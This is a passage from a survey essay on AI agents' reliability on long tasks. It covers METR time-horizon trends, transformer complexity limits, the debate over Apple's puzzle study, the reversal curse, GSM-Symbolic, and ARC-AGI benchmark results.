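| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.9 hours | a little over 1 hour |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more than three times too high for Opus 4.6. Between those two models, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold but the 80% horizon grew only four- to fivefold, which is bad news for anyone who needs a dependable agent. METR considers the two trends very similar, and in its original study both horizons doubled about every seven months.

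Part of it comes from how METR fits its curve, in which the 80% horizon equals

*T*₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β)

The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve makes that fraction smaller. A few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. When METR recalculated the results as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the model had passed more tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

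Predictions of the 99% horizon are even less certain. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but the half-life model gives it ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Why the average curve can mislead

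Ord has since dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. If it declines, an agent that gets through the early stages of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute.

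Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It will succeed on about 38% of four-hour tasks. If it had a single half-life, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be the square of that, or 15%. It actually succeeds on 25%, because nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. The average hazard falls as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and it could also explain why human success falls more slowly than a single half-life predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

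Repeated runs help to distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success as much as requiring a second successful run. In the example, two runs of the same four-hour task have a 25% chance of both succeeding, as does a single run of an eight-hour task. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao cites, found that the ordinary horizon in METR's data was only about 2.4 times as long. Longer tasks are therefore harder than a string of short ones, which points towards a hazard that rises within each task.

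That reading still assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for a set of steps and then for twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists the models had to work from. Asking for more steps without lengthening the lists had little effect on one model but contributed to the drop in accuracy on the other. Long jobs can be harder from the first step because there is more material to handle, and an agent might avoid some of that added difficulty by working from shorter notes.

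### METR's trend to November 2026

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a larger set of 228 tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes and found that horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, or every 89 days for those released since 2024.

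The models then began to exceed what the test could measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were that long.

METR therefore added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year.

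Horizons have grown about 27-fold in 20 months. If errors per step had a floor that scaling and post-training could not lower, horizons would have stopped growing at some length. Under the half-life model, requiring one more "nine" of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, shortens the horizon tenfold, and agents need 3.3 doublings to make that up. Ord estimated that this would take about two years. At the current pace it would take about one, if horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon. The figures for Opus 4.6 give some reason to doubt that they do.

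The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. People vary a lot in how long they take, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6's falls from 12 hours to just over seven if METR counts only private tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a few public ones.

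A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take people with how hard AI models found them. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent progress on long tasks is more impressive than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

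The tasks are unusually tidy. Most are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR compares the human completion times it uses to those of a new employee or freelancer, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

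*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's data on the research tasks its staff give to agents, to try to measure the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. Some of this gap may come from the estimates themselves, which are extrapolated from models' scores on a general index of capability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 18 months at METR's current rate if horizons for real work grew as fast as horizons on the test. But Naam found that from June to October 2026, the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

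## What a transformer can and cannot compute

A model may fail at a long task because small mistakes add up. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a transformer cannot perform enough steps for certain tasks, however it is trained. This claim is well founded for a model that has to answer immediately. Researchers disagree about how much of it still applies when the model can write out its reasoning or run a program.

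### A fixed number of layers

A transformer performs as many operations on an easy prompt as on a hard one of the same length. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) reports the number of operations that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, performed on prompts of 17 tokens. One prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and another asked for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve. Each took 109,243,372,873 operations, or about two per token for each of the model's roughly three billion weights.

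A transformer does more work per token as a text gets longer, because attention compares each new token with more earlier ones. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token.

Some tasks need many such operations. Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps them four times:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
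|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 4 and 5 | B D C E A |
| 1 and 3 | C D B E A |

The sequence of swaps matters, because the same swaps in reverse would give E C A B D. A person would normally update the order after every swap, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. A network could save time by combining swaps in pairs. With four swaps, it could combine 1 and 2 while it combines 3 and 4, then combine the two results, which takes two rounds. It would need ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

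### The class TC0

Computer scientists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains. A circuit is a network of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

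TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC0 if it answers without writing out intermediate steps.

TC0 includes some fairly hard problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, so this limit doesn't explain a model's mistakes in multiplication. Tracking the order of five cups is probably outside TC0. It belongs to NC1, a class whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, as the method of combining pairs does. Most specialists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but nobody has proved it.

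The limit also concerns inputs of any length, so it can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will fail. Combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes ten rounds. A network with dozens of layers has enough layers for this, so it might handle that many swaps if it learned the method during training.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on small transformers, most with four layers. Each problem was a series of 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects, and the network had to give their combined effect. There were 60 possible answers, so random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. Networks that learned to write down the running result after every rearrangement solved problems of every length. When the researchers erased these intermediate results before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Networks that did not write down intermediate results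 could solve only short problems, though extra layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

He and colleagues also prove that meaningless filler can't replace the notes. A row of dots lets the network do more work in parallel, but no dot carries a result for the next step to use. So on a problem this sequential, a transformer with filler does no better than guessing once the problem is long enough.

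The researchers then erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about the number of steps the problems require, because a finished chain often states the answer, and erasing the chain deletes the answer too. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, which fits this explanation.

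### What written steps add

A token that the model has written becomes part of its next input, so a result from the top layer can go back in at the bottom. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of *n* tokens:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
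| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the five cups |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes sorting a list, finding the shortest route between two places on a map, and multiplying matrices.

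The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To find out which symbol the machine reads next, attention looks up the last token that changed that place on the tape. If *t* is the number of intermediate tokens, then

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set that transformers can solve with *t* intermediate tokens. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer can therefore solve in *t* tokens any problem that a Turing machine can solve in *t* steps, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer without taking vastly longer.

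The result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard network. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for so many steps would often be impractical. Even so, their result implies that a transformer is limited by how many tokens it can practically write rather than by what it can compute.

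### The argument in "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. They estimate that an LLM performs about *N*²·*d* operations on a prompt of *N* tokens, where *d* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. They argue that if a prompt contains a task that takes *n*³ steps or more, with *n* smaller than *N*, an LLM or an agent built on one will unavoidably hallucinate.

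Sikka and Sikka's proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that some problems can't be solved in less than a certain amount of time. The theorem does not show that the tasks they choose are among those problems. One of their examples is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes *n*³ multiplications by the usual method. For two 100 × 100 matrices, that is a million multiplications. But these matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens and *N*² is at least 400 million. By their own estimate, then, the model performs more than enough operations to multiply the matrices.

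They also say that an LLM can't work out how many strings of *k* tokens can be made from *n* different tokens, because listing them all would take too long. The answer is simply *n*^*k*, so two tokens can make 1,024 strings of length ten. If a model used a shortcut like this to get the right answer, they would still count it as a hallucination, because the model did not carry out the task as they define it.

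The main problem is that their bound covers only one run of the network, and the network runs again for every token it produces. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens runs its network 10,000 times, and each run can use the results of earlier ones. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because the basic operation is no more powerful in a reasoning model. But a long calculation consists of small steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one token for each step.

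Their other, better reason is that some tasks need far more steps than a model can write. Confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every other route would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. The Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, needs only about 400 million steps because it reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities. That is still too many for a model to write out, but it could write the program and let an ordinary computer run it.

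Sikka and Sikka accept that several LLMs working together, or an LLM combined with other software, can do more than a single LLM can. Their theorem is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do, since most agents can run programs.

### Apple's four puzzles

The mathematics shows what a transformer with enough written steps could do, but real reasoning models may fall well short of it. In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger:

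- **Tower of Hanoi.** The puzzle from the million-step experiment takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves with *n* disks.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
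- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one top block at a time.

The models tested included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs roughly matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both types scored close to zero.

The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, but it began to shorten near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most models were far below their token limits. The team also gave the models a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so they only had to follow it, but the models failed at about the same size as before.

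The number of layers probably does not explain these failures. Each move in Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out from the current position, and the models could write down the position as often as needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. If so, the training data is a more likely cause than the architecture.

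Small, independent mistakes don't fully explain the collapse either. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disk puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. If the chance of error per move were constant, an 80% success rate over the 127 moves for seven disks would imply about 64% over the 255 moves for eight. The model must have become less accurate per move on the larger puzzle.

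### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely with Claude Opus. The paper made three main objections.

One explanation was that the models reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. In the revised version, Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well below the limit and suggests that the models stopped early instead of reaching it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made illegal or wrong moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255.

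Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was only part of the problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

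Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed these puzzles in a revised version, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

The number of moves needed to solve a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This takes about 200 trips, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

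Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. The program is a standard exercise, so the models may have memorized it. Still, the same kinds of model that could not reliably list 255 moves could produce all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk puzzle by writing code.

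Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools because they want to measure reasoning, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand although software could do it. That aim is reasonable for their study, but an employer who needs the answer has no reason to forbid the software.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus wrote in 2025 that Apple's results showed that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms. He acknowledged that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but said that we built computers to do such things reliably. He also noted that LLMs can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing Python code, though not reliably.

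In 2026 Marcus wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a new study from Tufts University had vindicated Apple. He dismissed Lawsen's reply as an error-ridden joke, but its objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, even if Lawsen meant the reply as a joke.

The Tufts team compared vision-language-action models, which control robots, with a "neurosymbolic" system that combined a neural network with a conventional planning program. On a three-block version of Tower of Hanoi, the combined system succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best robot model. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen in training, the combined system succeeded 78% of the time and the robot models never did. The combined system also used far less energy.

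This is good evidence for adding a planner to a robot, but weak evidence about reasoning models. Three blocks take only seven moves, which the models in Apple's study could easily list, and the robot models also had to see the blocks and move them. Marcus favours handing exact steps to conventional software, but an LLM also does this when it writes a program and runs it. An LLM can write a different program for each job, whereas the Tufts planner, as Marcus points out, was built for only one.

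### Nine puzzles with automatic checkers

A broader study followed in April 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine types of puzzle at five or six levels of difficulty. The models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could reason at length but could not use tools. A program checked every answer, so a model got no credit for a convincing explanation of a wrong solution.

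| Puzzle | Where the models failed |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All passed levels 1 and 2, but only Gemini and DeepSeek avoided collapse at level 4 |
| Water Jug (measuring an exact amount with two jugs) | All passed level 3, only Gemini passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a formula) | Most failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6 |
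| Checker Jumping | Several collapsed at level 2, while GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Graph colouring (giving connected points different colours) | All did well up to level 3, and most collapsed or failed at levels 4 and 5 |
| River Crossing | Most often collapsed from level 2, except Gemini and GPT-5 Pro |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed level 3, but only DeepSeek passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi passed level 1, and none passed a higher level |

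The ninth puzzle, in which letters stand for digits in a sum, was among the easier ones. Overall, GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini more than 70%. In nearly half of its attempts, Kimi gave no complete answer in the required format within its token budget, which the study calls collapse.

A model that uses a real algorithm can still fail suddenly as puzzles grow. The solution to Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so a model that followed the right algorithm with 99.5% accuracy per move would solve five disks 86% of the time, eight disks 28% and ten disks less than 1%. Utsho and colleagues argue that such a model would get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop therefore suggests reliance on superficial patterns, but a sudden drop alone is consistent with either kind of reasoning.

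Their results give little support for their further conclusion that the failures come from fundamental limitations and probably require changes to the architecture. DeepSeek did best on the Rubik's Cube and GPT-5 Pro on satisfiability, yet GPT-5 Pro collapsed on Tower of Hanoi at a level where DeepSeek did not. A limit common to all transformers would not produce such different rankings across puzzles. Some failures may also come from the input format. The models received each Sudoku as a string of 81 characters, and tokens that group several digits could make the rows and columns harder to follow.

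None of the six models was among the leading ones by the end of 2026, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than a year old when the study came out. Better models would probably collapse at higher levels, but they would still collapse somewhere if they had to write out every move, because the longest solutions would exceed any token budget.

### What running code changes

A model that can run programs doesn't need to write out every move. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the model chooses a suitable method and makes no mistakes.

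| Task | Written reasoning | Running a program |
|---|---|---|
| Following 1,000 swaps of five cups | 1,000 short steps | Almost instant |
| Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks | About 10 million tokens | Seconds |
| Shortest route through 20 cities, by Held–Karp | About 400 million steps | Minutes at most |
| The same method with 100 cities | Impossible in practice | Impossible in practice |
| Deciding whether any given program will stop | Impossible | Impossible |

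The last two limits apply to every computer. Good route-planning software can often handle 100 cities by ruling out large groups of routes at once, but an LLM can use that software too. Standard programs can also solve most of the nine puzzles in Utsho and colleagues' study at the sizes people normally attempt. The researchers leave tests with such tools to future work.

The limit on work per token comes from the transformer itself, unlike most of the limits in theorems about inevitable hallucination. But it is a reason to expect a plateau only where a model has to answer immediately or where writing out enough steps would cost too much. A network that tracked the cups internally might do the same job with fewer tokens, which would be a reason to prefer it on cost.

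Running code does not prevent every error. The model has to realise that a task needs a program, and the models in Apple's study often cut their reasoning short when they needed more of it. The model also has to turn the task into code correctly, because a computer will run a program even if its rules are wrong. People make this mistake too. Utsho and colleagues' published checker for Checker Jumping lets a piece jump over any other, although the rules allow jumps only over a piece of the opposite colour.

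## Failures on problems unlike the training data

Running code helps only if the model has understood the task, and some researchers doubt that LLMs understand much beyond what their training covered. They claim that models do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail when those problems are changed slightly, in ways that would not trouble a person who could solve the originals.

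Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes it harder for people too, so the collapse in reasoning models' accuracy on large puzzles doesn't show a special weakness with new problems. A better test is to change a problem in a way that keeps it about as easy for people, then measure how far the model's accuracy falls.

Such tests are hard to interpret because developers rarely publish their training data. When a model solves a problem, outsiders can't tell whether it worked out the answer or had been trained on a close copy. Searching for exact copies isn't enough, because developers can also train on thousands of machine-written variations. In 2025 at least one model's reasoning showed that it had been trained on material about a test called ARC-AGI. While working on the test's grids of digits, it correctly matched digits to the colours the test uses, although the prompt didn't mention colours.

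### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

One way around the secrecy is to teach a model facts that it can't have seen. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented people such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 further on sentences about them. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

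| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models and models trained on more facts did no better.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

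This is a failure of recall. If the prompt states that A is B, the model can easily conclude that B is A. But training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" adjusts the weights to make the title more likely after the name, without making the name more likely after the title.

Changing how models are trained can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps. GLM got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept whole, as in "space to travel to woman first the was Valentina Tereshkova". These models did far better on reversed facts than conventionally trained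 models given the same amount of compute. All these models are transformers, so the curse comes mainly from the training objective and the data. More text alone won't fix it, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

A newer model's ability to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would be weak evidence that it had overcome the reversal curse, since the study made that fact famous. A reasoning model can also work around the curse by listing likely candidates and checking each one in the direction it learned, and an agent can search the web. The curse should cause the most errors on obscure facts that a model can neither guess nor look up.

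### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Another approach is to alter problems that models have probably seen. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 tended to do better on the original questions than on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was probably due to some of the original questions being in the training data, although the original numbers may also have been slightly easier. For GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary LLM in the study, the drop was already negligible.

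The study also treats variation in scores between question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. But luck alone can produce a gap that large. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 13 points.

Adding an irrelevant detail to the questions lowered the accuracy of every model, in the worst case by more than 65%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question without the extra detail didn't help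 most of them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that LLMs imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and can't reason logically. The kiwi answers do look like imitation, since school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't use. But a pupil used to such problems might make the same mistake. The researchers assume that a child who understood the mathematics would not, but they didn't test any children, so they don't establish their claim about people.

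### A soccer match with altered rules

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir et al., 2026) used an even simpler task. The model reads a commentary on a penalty shoot-out in which each side takes five shots, and names the winner. The researchers then changed the rules, for instance by awarding a point for every miss, but the task still required only counting to five. They tested each of 14 models on 100 matches under each set of rules.

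| Rules | Five cheap models | Seven more expensive models | Two reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | 98.4% | 93.3% | 100% |
| A miss earns the point | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Net at a ball, and a miss earns the point | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

Problems about shooting nets at balls hardly lowered the models' scores, but problems that rewarded misses did. Gemma 2 27B's score fell the most, from 81% to 48%. That model is in the "expensive" group, but the groups are based on price per token, and this one includes several old or small models, so the table doesn't show that more capable models do worse.

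The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes, but they made some when the prompt included three worked examples. They got only 91% right when misses earned the point. However, Albright and colleagues drew the questions for that experiment from the half that had been hardest for models, and the average score also fell under ordinary rules, from 96% to 85%. The drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of new rules in particular.

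None of the 14 models dates from 2026. Ordinary LLMs had this weakness in 2024, but by 2025 reasoning had removed it on a task this simple. Models' 100% scores on this test don't show how they would handle less obvious changes.

### ARC-AGI

The best-known test of solving unfamiliar problems is the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers, ARC Prize, keep the puzzles used for official scores private.

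People can solve these puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This doesn't mean a typical person would solve every puzzle.

LLMs made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 at first. Scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3% in May 2025.

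ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a solution found by long trial and error earns little. At launch, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

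The table shows later performance. It combines ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-setup scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
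| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

(Reports in November put Fable's standard score at 79%.)

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. A setup adapted to the developer's software preserves that reasoning and summarises long histories. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned, but with the adapted setup it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. The model therefore seems to have lost most of its points because it forgot its earlier reasoning, and few because it couldn't work out strange rules. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, but the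 adapted one is closer to how people play, since they remember what they were thinking a move ago.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them. In its notes, it recorded each game's objects and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and felt that the notes vindicated his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize sees meaningful progress towards generalisation but points out that its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals.

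### General ability or wider training

These scores may mean that models have become better at handling problems that are new to them, or that developers have trained them on so many kinds of problem that puzzles like these are no longer new.

A system can score well on a test of unfamiliar problems without having general ability. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. o3 scored 3%, although it could do many tasks that such a small network could not.

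The people who design an agent can also supply some of its ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 using a free Qwen model run offline on a few graphics chips. In each game, the agent tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It wasn't trained on the test games, so it learned their rules as it played. But Frieder designed that routine for this kind of game, and credits the scores to many such choices together. An employer with an unfamiliar job wouldn't have an agent designed for it.

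Models that do well on one version of ARC have often done poorly on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general skill at finding rules, we might expect these models to score higher on ARC-AGI-3. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploration and memory, and the test setup accounts for part of the gap. The news site The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the loss of its reasoning after each action.

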